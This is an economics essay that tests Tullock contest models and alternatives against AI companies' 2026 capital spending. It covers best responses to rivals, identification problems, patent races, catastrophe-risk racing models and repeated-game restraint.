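In a Tullock contest with constant unit costs, if rivals raise their total effort by 1%, a firm with a 25% chance of winning should cut its own effort by 1%, and a firm with a 70% chance should raise its effort by 0.3%. If costs are quadratic instead, the first firm should cut its effort by only a third of 1%.

*Strategic Behavior in Contests* (Dixit, 1987) examines what contestants do if they can commit to an effort before their rivals choose. In a contest between two unequal players, a favourite that moves first commits to more than its equilibrium effort, which leads the underdog to reduce its own. An underdog that moves first commits to less than its equilibrium effort, and the favourite then reduces its effort too. With many players, a player that moves first commits to more than its equilibrium effort if none of its rivals has a better than even chance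 of winning.

A contestant should respond to its rivals' increases by spending more only if its chance of winning is above one half, and only one contestant can have such a chance. If the prize and costs had stayed the same during 2026, at most one of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft should have responded this way. But in October all four planned to spend more than they had planned in January.

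Amazon's three rivals raised their combined plans from about $445 billion to $510 billion, or 15%. (Microsoft's January figure is an estimate, but Alphabet and Meta alone raised theirs by 11%.) Under the model, if Amazon had a 25% chance of winning, it should have cut its own plan from $200 billion to about $170 billion with constant unit costs, or to about $190 billion with quadratic costs. Amazon instead raised its plan to $220 billion. Meta also went against the model's prediction for an underdog. It announced its increase in January, when Goldman described it as trailing three rivals.

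### A bigger prize or different payoffs

The simplest explanation for these increases that fits the model is that the prize grew for everyone. For a firm with a 25% chance of winning and constant unit costs, the best response rises by about 2% for each 1% increase in the prize and falls by about 1% for each 1% increase in rivals' effort. If the prize and rivals' effort both grow by 10%, the firm should raise its own effort by 10%. The larger prize outweighs the firm's negative response to its rivals, so that response isn't visible in its total effort.

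There is good evidence that the market grew. *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) reported that Google's cloud revenue was 82% higher than a year before. Revenue is not the same as the prize, but such fast growth gave Google reason to raise its estimate of what winning is worth.

If the prize grew because developers' own spending enlarged the market, the model still predicts in most cases that a firm will cut its effort when its rivals raise theirs. When a 1% rise in total effort enlarges the prize by g%, with g below 1, a firm responds by raising its effort only if its chance of winning exceeds 1/(2 − g). If g is ½, that threshold is two thirds, so even fewer firms should raise their effort than with a fixed prize. All firms should raise their effort in response to their rivals only if g is above 1, which means that the prize grows proportionally faster than total effort.

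The other explanation is that companies face payoffs unlike those in the model. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes cloud companies' capital expenditure as partly defensive, because a company that doesn't invest may lose business customers and partnerships with model developers. That risk alone would make a company spend more, but the company would still cut back when its rivals expand. If winning brings $100 billion and losing costs $50 billion, a company competes exactly as it would for a prize of $150 billion.

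The loss from being beaten makes a company follow its rivals only if that loss grows as they spend more. Suppose the loss is proportional to rivals' total effort, perhaps because a bigger lead lets them take more of the loser's existing customers. A firm with constant unit costs and a 25% chance of winning then raises its effort when its rivals do if the loss makes up more than half of what is at stake.

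Overconfidence could have the same effect. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris describe an overconfident contestant as one that multiplies its own effort by some factor when estimating its chance of winning. In a contest among five equal developers, a factor above four would make each believe it had more than a 50% chance, and each would then respond to a rival's increase in spending by increasing its own. A developer that confident would have to think one of its chips did the work of more than four of a rival's.

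### What correlation cannot show

Companies' spending can rise together because the prize has grown or because they copy each other. In one hypothetical industry, the prize grows by 10% and every company ends up spending 10% more, even though each cuts back in response to its rivals, as the model predicts. In another, the prize stays the same, but one company raises its budget by 10% and the rest copy it. An analyst who compared each company's budget with its rivals' would find the same perfect correlation in both industries. Economists call this the reflection problem, by analogy with the difficulty of telling whether a person moves a mirror image or the image moves the person.

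If the same events keep affecting all the companies, more years of data won't show whether they are responding to each other. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft all began to raise their AI investment substantially in 2023, while Apple did not. The four may have been responding to each other's spending, or they may all have concluded from ChatGPT's success that AI was worth more than they had thought. Apple's decision doesn't show which explanation is right, because Apple may have expected less from winning or may never have joined the contest.

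The timing of announcements doesn't settle whether developers respond to their rivals either. In July 2026 Alphabet raised its spending forecast by $15 billion a week before its main rivals reported, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*. Meta then raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. Meta may have been reacting to Alphabet, but a week is a short time to revise a plan for data centres, and Meta also had its own sales figures to go on. Sometimes investors link the budgets. Bleeker (2026), in *Meta’s CFO Says “Our Expectation Is That Compute Will Be Even More Central”*, reports that analysts asked Meta about its 2027 spending in April, on the same evening that Alphabet announced a significant increase for that year.

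An analyst could try to control for the common events, but some of them are hard to measure. More expensive components raised every company's costs during the year. In September, industry leaders called for slower AI development, which made investors nervous about the whole sector (Reuters, *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings*, 2026). If all the companies had cut their budgets afterwards, the cuts would have been weak evidence of how they react to one another.

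### Looking for a shock to one company

A usable test needs an event that changes one company's effort without changing the prize or its rivals' costs. The analyst calculates how much each rival should change its budget and records these predictions before looking at what the rivals did. Because budgets are rising anyway, the analyst has to compare each rival's actual budget with what it had planned before the event.

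The predicted reactions are small. Suppose an accident forces one of five equal developers to cut its spending by 20%, from $160 billion to $128 billion. With constant unit costs, each of the other four should raise its spending by 3.5%, to about $166 billion. Companies revise their yearly plans by more than that for ordinary reasons, so a test needs either a large shock or many shocks.

On 28 October 2026, Microsoft cut its spending forecast from about $175 billion to $170 billion because of late deliveries, which looks like a chance to test how rivals respond. If the four big spenders were identical contestants with constant unit costs, each of the other three should have added about $1 billion. Amazon and Alphabet left their forecasts unchanged, and Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, which raised the midpoint by $2.5 billion.

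This provides almost no evidence either way. The predicted change is a tenth of the width of Alphabet's and Meta's forecast ranges, and all four companies reported within days of each other. Microsoft's spending was also only delayed. It expects the capacity in the first half of 2027, and a rival has little reason to respond to a gap that will soon close. The delay may also have affected other companies. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) notes that IREN, a company that rents out AI computing, moved its own revenue target into 2027, and firms like IREN can have several customers.

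Even a clear increase by the rivals could have been a response to customer demand rather than to the AI race. Microsoft has more customers than it can serve, so a delay sends some of them to Amazon and Google, which would then need more data centres even if they didn't care about the race.

An accounting change can look like a spending shock, as an earlier change in Microsoft's forecast shows. In July Microsoft (2026) raised the assumed life of its data centres from 15 years to 25, which meant that fewer of its future leases would count as capital expenditure. The company lowered its forecast to $175 billion and said that its investment plans were otherwise unchanged. An analyst who treated the lower forecast as a spending cut would have been testing whether rivals responded to an accounting change.

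The Chinese developer DeepSeek caused a much bigger shock when it released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 performed close to the best American reasoning models, and DeepSeek had reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model. If this meant a rival had suddenly become stronger, the Tullock model predicts that each American company would cut its spending unless it had a better than even chance of winning. Many investors seem to have expected cuts, because Nvidia's shares fell by 17% on 27 January. But over the next two weeks Alphabet announced a capital budget of $75 billion for 2025, up from about $52 billion in 2024, and Amazon announced one of about $100 billion.

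Those increases are weaker evidence against the Tullock model than they would be if R1 had made only DeepSeek more efficient. DeepSeek published R1 and described its methods, which made every developer more efficient. When everyone's costs fall in the same proportion, the Tullock model predicts that budgets stay the same and buy more effective compute. R1 may also have raised estimates of the prize by showing that reasoning models could be cheap enough for wide use. The companies had probably drawn up most of their 2025 budgets before R1 appeared.

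A company's withdrawal from frontier training should have the opposite effect, leading the remaining developers to spend more. Inflection AI, a Californian start-up that had raised $1.3 billion in 2023, largely stopped competing at the frontier in March 2024, when Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff. If four equal developers faced a fifth that contributed 2% of total effort, its exit should have made each of them spend about 1.4% more. Developers' actual budgets were growing by many times that. Some of Inflection's effort also moved to Microsoft with its staff rather than leaving the contest.

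Another weakness of withdrawals as evidence is that rivals' spending can cause them. A contestant in the model leaves when even its best response would lose money, as He and colleagues point out. A small developer is therefore most likely to leave just after its rivals have raised their spending, or when they are about to. An analyst who saw high spending after the exit could wrongly conclude that the exit caused it.

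American restrictions on chip exports to China came closer to a shock that hit only some contestants. The October 2022 rules made it harder for Chinese developers to get advanced chips, so American developers competing for the same prize should have spent more. They did, but the release of ChatGPT less than eight weeks later gave them another reason to increase spending.

### What executives say drives their budgets

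Executives could in principle settle the question by explaining how they choose their budgets. They most often cite customer demand. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* says the company's first 2026 budget, $175–185 billion, was meant to meet customer demand and exploit new opportunities. When it later sold new shares, Alphabet (2026) raised the range to $180–190 billion and again cited surging demand. Fitzgerald quotes Amazon's management as calling AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and predicting that its cloud business would grow more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028.

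They also fear investing too little. "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting," Mark Zuckerberg told analysts in October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates* adds that he was building capacity early in case AI reached important milestones sooner than expected. A year later Alphabet's president, Ruth Porat, gave a similar reason for investing ahead of need: "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*).

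Developers mention rivals less directly. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said that a substantial amount of compute goes towards training models "to be a leading lab". Hess reports that OpenAI raised its spending projection to give its models an edge while developers compete intensely for compute. In October 2025 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said, "We know we're behind. We do need to spend," as quoted by Directions on Microsoft (2025). She was discussing capacity, so she probably meant that Microsoft was behind its customers' demand, not its rivals.

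These statements are weak evidence about best responses. Executives make most of them to investors, who would rather hear that the company is spending to meet unmet demand than to keep up with a competitor. A wish to lead is also compatible with almost any reaction to rivals' spending, because in the model every contestant wants to win, yet most spend less when their rivals spend more. It would be more informative if an executive said how the budget would change if a particular rival doubled or halved its own.

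Some statements imply that part of the budget doesn't depend on the race. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said in July that the company could use its capacity to serve valuable products "regardless of whether our models are on the frontier". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was willing to turn down business that was too concentrated, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. A year later he told analysts that Microsoft might sell capacity to large customers if the price was right, and would otherwise be patient. He was describing a company that considers prices and its mix of customers rather than trying to match its rivals' totals.

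A developer's statements about its spending are stronger evidence when acting on them is expensive. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 7% after it raised its spending forecast in July. They fell by 13% after it reported third-quarter capital expenditure of $51.4 billion and negative free cash flow, according to Subhani (2026), in *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising*. Alphabet kept its 2026 forecast and still expected a significant increase in 2027. It evidently believes the investment is worth making, but the reason could be demand, fear of its rivals or both.

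### How fast budgets can change

A company can best-respond only if it can change its spending. Alphabet has $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations, which together are more than five times its 2026 budget. If such contracts allow only small changes each year, they make the swings described earlier less likely.

Companies have more freedom to slow down than the size of their commitments suggests. Hood said in July that chips have relatively short lead times, so Microsoft can buy fewer of them if demand weakens. About two thirds of its capital expenditure that quarter went on short-lived equipment, mainly chips. Meta plans to prepare data centres and networks for 2028 and later, and to decide on the servers when it knows how many it needs. Speeding up is harder, because a company needs a finished data centre before it can install more chips.

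*GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, assumes that compute investment takes one to four years to adjust, with a default of two. If this adjustment time is loosely treated as the time scale in the equation of Elkind and colleagues, developers would close about 39% of the gap to their best response in a year at the default, and 22% to 63% across the full range. All of these figures are below the 80% limit given earlier for five identical developers with constant unit costs. However, the adjustment time is a modelling choice rather than a measurement of how companies behave.

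When the prize keeps growing, so does equilibrium spending, and developers that adjust slowly can stay below it indefinitely. Suppose that the prize doubles every year and that five identical developers know its current size but see only what their rivals spent last year. If each developer closes 39% of the gap between its last spending and its best response each year, spending settles at about 88% of the equilibrium for the current prize. If each closes 22%, it settles at about 55%.

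Full jumps produce the opposite error. If the prize doubles every year, the growing swings described earlier for five developers die down, because last year's overshoot is small relative to this year's prize. But the developers' spending settles 39% above the equilibrium, because each developer underestimates its rivals' spending by half and so spends too much itself.

Fictitious play relies on even older information. The table shows what happens if the same five developers start at the equilibrium, the prize doubles for ten years, and they best-respond to different summaries of their rivals' past spending.

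| What each developer responds to | That figure as a share of rivals' actual spending | Spending relative to the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of all past years | 11% | 131% |
| Average with half the weight on the latest year | 33% | 153% |
| Last year only | 50% | 139% |
| Last year's figure, doubled | 100% | 100% |

After ten years, the plain average equals what rivals spent between three and four years earlier, and it becomes more out of date each year. An average that always gives half its weight to the latest year stays between one and two years behind. Using this more current average doesn't bring spending closer to the equilibrium here, because a developer that thinks its rivals spend very little also thinks it can beat them by spending little. Only the developers that extrapolate the trend reach the equilibrium.

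Real budgets have grown almost this fast. Alphabet spent about $31 billion in 2022 and expects to spend roughly $200 billion in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. A rival that responded to Alphabet's average for 2022–2025 would be responding to about $52 billion, a quarter of the current budget. A competent finance department wouldn't use that average, because Alphabet publishes its spending plans and updates them every quarter. These forecasts make it more feasible to best-respond to current plans than fictitious play assumes, but they don't show how much of the total goes into the race.

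### Estimates from other industries

There seems to be no published estimate of how much one AI or cloud company changes its investment in response to another's. The closest evidence is about research spending in other industries.

In *Racing to Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) used data on individual research programmes at ten large pharmaceutical companies to test whether companies invested more when their rivals did. They found that rivals' investments were only weakly correlated once they allowed for scientific opportunities that attracted everyone. Much of what looked like racing was companies responding to the same discoveries, which could plausibly also explain why AI budgets have risen together. The weak correlation doesn't support the Tullock model either, because the model predicts that a company with many rivals will cut its spending noticeably when they spend more.

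Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, used a broader sample of American companies between 1981 and 2001. They separated companies that sold similar products from companies that worked on similar technologies. To isolate cause and effect, they used changes in tax credits, which made research cheaper for some companies than for others. More research by product rivals lowered a company's market value, as in a contest. But companies tended to do more research when those rivals did, whereas the model predicts that any company except a favourite would do less. The result is an average over many industries, so it can't establish what a handful of AI developers would do.

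The tax-credit method could work for AI if analysts found cost changes that affected one developer's data centres but not its rivals', such as a state ending a tax exemption where only one developer builds. In the example with five developers, a 10% rise in one developer's unit costs should cut its spending from $160 billion to $118 billion and raise each rival's to $169 billion. If the rivals also cut their planned spending, they would not be best-responding in the way the model assumes.

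## Other models of the race and how their predictions differ

A company that raises its budget whenever its rivals do would be making a mistake in most Tullock contests, but in some other economic models of firms that spend to get ahead, that would be its best response.

### When the highest effort always wins

An all-pay auction has the same rules as a Tullock contest, except that the contestant with the highest effort always wins. A Tullock contest approaches this auction as its decisiveness increases without limit.

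Suppose two identical firms compete in this way for $200. Neither can settle on a fixed budget, because a rival that guessed the amount could win by spending a dollar more. In equilibrium, each firm picks its spending at random, with every amount from zero to $200 equally likely. A firm that spends $60 then wins 30% of the time, and a 30% chance of $200 is worth $60. Every other amount in that range also breaks even on average, so none is better than another. Each firm spends $100 on average, twice as much as in the raffle. Their combined spending therefore averages $200, the full value of the prize, and exceeds it half of the time.

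Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) worked out the equilibria for any number of firms in *The All-Pay Auction with Complete Information*. If five identical developers compete for $1 trillion and all behave alike, each spends $200 billion on average. But each spends less than $10 billion about a third of the time and more than $500 billion about a sixth of the time. Total spending averages $1 trillion however many identical firms compete, even if costs rise steeply, whereas quadratic costs halve spending in a Tullock contest.

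Unequal costs reduce spending much more in the auction than in the raffle. If tickets cost A $1 and B $2, and the prize is $200, B stays out of the auction half the time. Each firm spends $50 on average, so total spending is $100, down from $200 when costs are equal. In the raffle, the total falls only from $100 to $89. In both models the two firms spend the same amount as each other on average, so equal budgets can't show which model is right. Frequent withdrawals by the higher-cost firm would be evidence for the auction.

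A contestant in an all-pay auction would also keep its budget secret. The big cloud companies announce theirs months ahead, so a rival would know exactly how much to beat. They are therefore probably not in such an auction, at least with their total budgets.

### Patent races

In a patent race, money buys speed. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, studied races in which each firm pays for its research at the start and then waits for a breakthrough that could come at any time. Let hᵢ be firm i's breakthrough rate per year, H the sum of all firms' rates, and δ the discount rate. Before costs, the race is worth this much to the firm:

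V·hᵢ/(δ + H) = V·[H/(δ + H)]·[hᵢ/H]

The last factor is the firm's share of the total, as in Tullock's raffle. The middle factor discounts the prize because the winner has to wait for it. Baye and Hoppe (2003) proved in *The Strategic Equivalence of Rent-Seeking, Innovation, and Patent-Race Games* that such races are Tullock contests in which the prize depends on total effort. The two games have the same best responses and the same equilibrium, so we cannot tell from budgets alone which one firms are playing.

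Accounting for the wait before a breakthrough changes the predictions only slightly. The discount rate has the same effect as an extra rival whose effort never changes. If the industry expects a breakthrough in two years and discounts at 10% a year, a firm should respond to its rivals' increases by raising its own effort only if it contributes over 60% of the industry's total effort, compared with 50% without discounting.

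Lee and Wilde (1980) instead assume that firms pay for research year by year and stop paying when someone wins. This one change reverses how firms react to their rivals' spending. Extra speed costs less in total if the race will end soon, so each firm spends more when its rivals do, whether it is ahead or behind.

The difference can be large. Suppose the prize is $1 trillion, the discount rate is 10%, spending $100 billion gives a firm a breakthrough rate of 20% a year, and quadrupling that spending doubles the rate. If firms pay at the start, increasing the number of firms from two to four lowers each firm's outlay from $121 billion to $86 billion. If they pay as they go, the same increase raises each firm's spending from $59 billion to $77 billion a year.

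AI developers commit to some of their compute spending early and can stop the rest later. Anthropic's multi-year contracts resemble a payment at the start of the race, while its short-term compute resembles research that a firm can stop paying for. Predicting how a developer reacts to its rivals would therefore require knowing how much of its spending it could cancel if it lost the race.

### Taking turns in the lead

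A patent race ends with one breakthrough, but AI developers release new models every few months. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* models these repeated releases as a pre-emption game, in which a firm gains by moving before its rival. In its demand estimates, a developer's market share would rise from 27% to 46% if it moved 0.3 standard deviations of capability ahead of equal rivals, or fall to 14% if it dropped the same distance behind.

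The possible gain of 19 percentage points is larger than the possible loss of 13. A firm whose rivals keep pace therefore does better by jumping ahead or falling back than by staying level, unless costs rise steeply enough to cancel the difference. The model's quadratic adjustment costs don't rise steeply enough near a tie, so there is no smooth symmetric equilibrium. A developer 0.3 standard deviations behind invests almost nothing, while one 0.3 ahead invests enough to keep up with the frontier. In a two-firm Tullock contest with a common prize, the leader and the laggard spend the same amount.

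A simpler version has two developers that decide each month whether to pay a fixed cost to release a frontier model. If a release costs 0.4–0.8% of the market's annual revenue, each developer releases four to six times a year and the lead changes eight to twelve times. If it costs 4–6%, each releases slightly more than once a year and the lead changes two or three times. Between 1% and 3%, best responses cycle and there is no equilibrium unless the developers randomise. In the equilibria without randomisation, they never release in the same month. A cartel would release less often than competing developers do.

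The evidence on timing is mixed. Leading developers do release several times a year, but Anthropic's typical one-week gap is too short for a model with monthly steps to capture. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* reports that developers improve more in categories where they lag. Laggards that were giving up would do the opposite, although a developer's weakest category may just be the easiest to improve.

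### Racing under a shared risk of disaster

Several recent models add a disaster that would harm every firm. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two firms decide how valuable artificial general intelligence must be before they deploy it. Competition leads them to deploy at a value of

I/[π(1 − 2S)]

where I is the cost of deployment, π the probability that it is safe, and S the share of the market left to the loser. The socially best threshold is [I + 2(1 − π)D]/π, where D is the cost of ruin. With I at $100 billion, π at 90%, D at $500 billion and nothing for the loser, firms deploy at $111 billion, half the social threshold of $222 billion.

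The proof covers a market in which the winner takes everything. If the loser in this example kept 30%, the competitive threshold would rise to $278 billion and firms would wait longer than is best for society. The prediction that developers will move dangerously fast therefore depends on how much a developer loses by coming second.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study how far two firms develop a technology before stopping for good. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm and disappears once both have stopped. A firm continues as long as further progress raises its profit at a faster rate than the hazard, which is the rate at which disaster would end that profit. In one version, the firms share a growing market according to their capabilities, and the latest they can stop is

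T = (1/κ)·ln[(β + γ/2)/λ₀]

In one example, a firm's progress enlarges its prize at rate β = 0.3, and the hazard starts at λ₀ = 0.2 and grows at rate κ = 0.4. The parameter γ is the sensitivity of market shares to a lead. If γ = 0, firms split the market evenly whatever their capabilities, and they stop after 1.0 units of time. If γ = 1, they stop somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5 units.

That result assumes that each firm sees immediately when its rival stops. If firms find out slowly enough, there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. So, unlike in the standard Tullock contest, a developer's behaviour should depend on how dangerous it thinks the technology is and how well it can observe its rivals' restraint.

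*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a fixed pace. It compares constant racing with a strategy of restraint, in which a leader may pause until its rival catches up and both then keep pace with safety research. A firm that slows down gives up some growth in profit, and it gives up more if its rival does not slow down too, because the rival's progress continues to cut into its profit.

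In one of their examples, full-speed development raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half that speed. If the hazard is below 0.5, firms that start level cannot sustain permanent restraint. If it is above 1, constant racing is not an equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1, permanent restraint and constant racing are both possible, so a forecaster would need to know what the firms expect of each other. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slowed down against a rival determined to race would earn only 1.5% less than if it raced.

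### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

Gan tries to measure how much the contest itself speeds up AI development. In his model of three labs, each month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard but postpones the rewards. If one rule bound all three labs, they would accept another month of delay whenever it reduced the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25%, the monthly discount rate. A lab that decides alone bears only a third of the hazard it adds, which raises this minimum to 0.75%. The chance to beat its rivals raises the minimum by another 7.5 percentage points.

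| | Length of the takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| No prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all labs | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first thus closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If each lab instead first had to bear the full hazard of its own research, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards would close only 39% of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65%, or 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

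Gan fits the strength of the contest to an assumed research share, so these percentages are not estimates from developers' behaviour. The fitted strength would therefore include the effect of anything else that makes labs hurry, such as overconfidence.

In Gan's model, if one lab cut its research almost to nothing, the other two would reduce theirs from 50% of compute to 35%. In a Tullock contest with three identical firms, if one nearly withdrew, the others would spend about an eighth more. The predictions differ only for large cuts, because rivals in Gan's baseline would not respond to a very small one.

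### Earlier models of AI races

The first of these models to become well known, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), is about safety, and its teams do not choose a budget. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses how many precautions to take. The team with the highest capability minus precautions wins, and a disaster is more likely if the winner took fewer precautions. More teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger.

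Information about rivals' capabilities also increases the risk, because a team that knows its rivals are close has more reason to cut corners. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, the information is about whether a rival has stopped, and seeing a rival stop makes it safer to stop too.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) adds a safety choice to a Tullock contest. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety, and its chance of winning equals its share of total performance. Better performance can make a system harder to keep safe. If performance rises by 1%, safety falls by θ% unless the developer spends more on safety.

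When performance and safety both grow with the square root of compute, a higher compute price makes disaster less likely only if θ is above 1. Developers respond to the higher price by buying less compute for both purposes, and when θ is above 1, the fall in performance improves safety more than the fall in safety effort reduces it. The higher price can also change developers' budgets, unlike in the plain Tullock contest, because it changes the chance that there will be a prize to win.

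Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as one wishes, because that developer can then win while still being careful. But smaller subsidies can make disaster more likely, and often do when the favoured developer is only slightly more cautious than its rivals.

### Building for customers

There may be no race. A cloud company may build data centres until the rent it expects from the last one just covers its cost. Its budget would then follow its customers' orders and would fall if they cancelled, even if its rivals kept building.

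Such a company still responds to competitors, because their data centres lower rents. In Cournot's model, firms choose quantities and the market sets the price. If the demand curve is a straight line, each firm cuts its capacity by half a unit for every unit that rivals add. In a Tullock contest, an underdog also cuts back when rivals expand, but a dominant firm expands too, so the direction of a firm's response distinguishes the two models only if the firm is dominant. Entry also has a smaller proportional effect in Cournot's model. Going from two identical firms to four, with constant unit costs, raises total capacity by 20%, whereas it raises total effort in the raffle by 50%.

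The *Economic Depreciation* paper estimates how much demand a model developer needs to justify a training run. Model versions lose market share so fast that a run costing $100 million to $1 billion must produce annualized sales of roughly $0.3–3 billion within a month of launch. Anthropic's annualized revenue is far above that range, so customers could plausibly pay for runs of that size even if there were no prize for winning a race.

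In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on research compute as on the final training runs of the models they released. In most of the paper's calculations, their revenue minus the cost of serving users was less than the value their models lost that year. This suggests they were investing for later profits, though a company in a fast-growing market may do so without racing anyone.

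### Restraint among firms that keep meeting

The one-round equilibrium assumes that contestants compete only once. If they expect to compete again, each can spend less than the equilibrium amount as long as the others do, and return to that amount if anyone spends more.

Suppose five developers compete for $1 trillion every year and each halves its equilibrium spending, from $160 billion to $80 billion. Each then expects a yearly profit of $120 billion instead of $40 billion. A developer that abandons this restraint would spend $246 billion and expect a profit of about $189 billion that year, but only $40 billion a year afterwards, when all five return to equilibrium spending. Restraint pays if the developer values a dollar of next year's profit at 46 cents or more today. At an interest rate of 10%, this requires at least a 51% chance that the race will continue for another year.

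If the others took two years to notice the breach, the required chance would be 75%. For two developers that see each other's spending every year, it would be 28%. Restraint is therefore easiest among a few firms with visible budgets, and it fails if they expect the next round to be decisive. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* similarly finds that the longer developers can keep models secret before deployment, the larger the lead a cheater can build and the harder restraint is to sustain.

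Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In September he called for slower development, and the leaders of several rival companies expressed support.

Chatbot subscribers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the leaders' public support amounted to an unlawful agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Later that month six companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development, so in his model it doesn't slow the race. He argues for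 treating standards on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices, but does not conclude that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

If developers were holding back in a repeated contest, several would spend less than their one-round best responses, and if one stopped holding back, the others would raise their budgets in response. Public support for a slowdown is not evidence that developers are restraining their spending in this way.

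### The predictions side by side

The table assumes a fixed prize and, for total spending and entry, identical firms.

| Model | Total spending | Reaction when rivals spend more | Leader and laggard | Effect of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tullock contest | Part of the prize, less if costs rise steeply | Spend more only with a better than even chance of winning | Equal budgets if there are two; with more, a high-cost firm may stay out | Higher total, less per firm |
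| All-pay auction | The whole prize on average | Narrowly outspend a known budget, or quit | Laggard often stays out | Same average total, less per firm |
| Patent race, paid at the start | As in a Tullock contest whose prize loses value with waiting | Spend more only with well over half of total effort | As in a Tullock contest | Higher total, less per firm |
| Patent race, paid as it runs | Depends on how soon someone wins | Spend more | Both spend more when the other does | More per firm each year |
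| Pre-emption game | Depends on the cost and frequency of releases | Jump ahead or fall back | They take turns in the lead, or the laggard almost stops investing | Not modelled |
| Race with a shared disaster | Lower when the danger is greater | Often race if rivals race, and hold back if they do | Leader may pause while the laggard catches up | In Gan's baseline, each lab races harder |
| Building for customers | Set by demand, with no prize | Build less, even if dominant | Each follows its own orders and costs | Higher total, less per firm |
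| Repeated contest | Below the one-round equilibrium | Return to full spending after a breach | Both hold back while restraint lasts | Restraint becomes harder |
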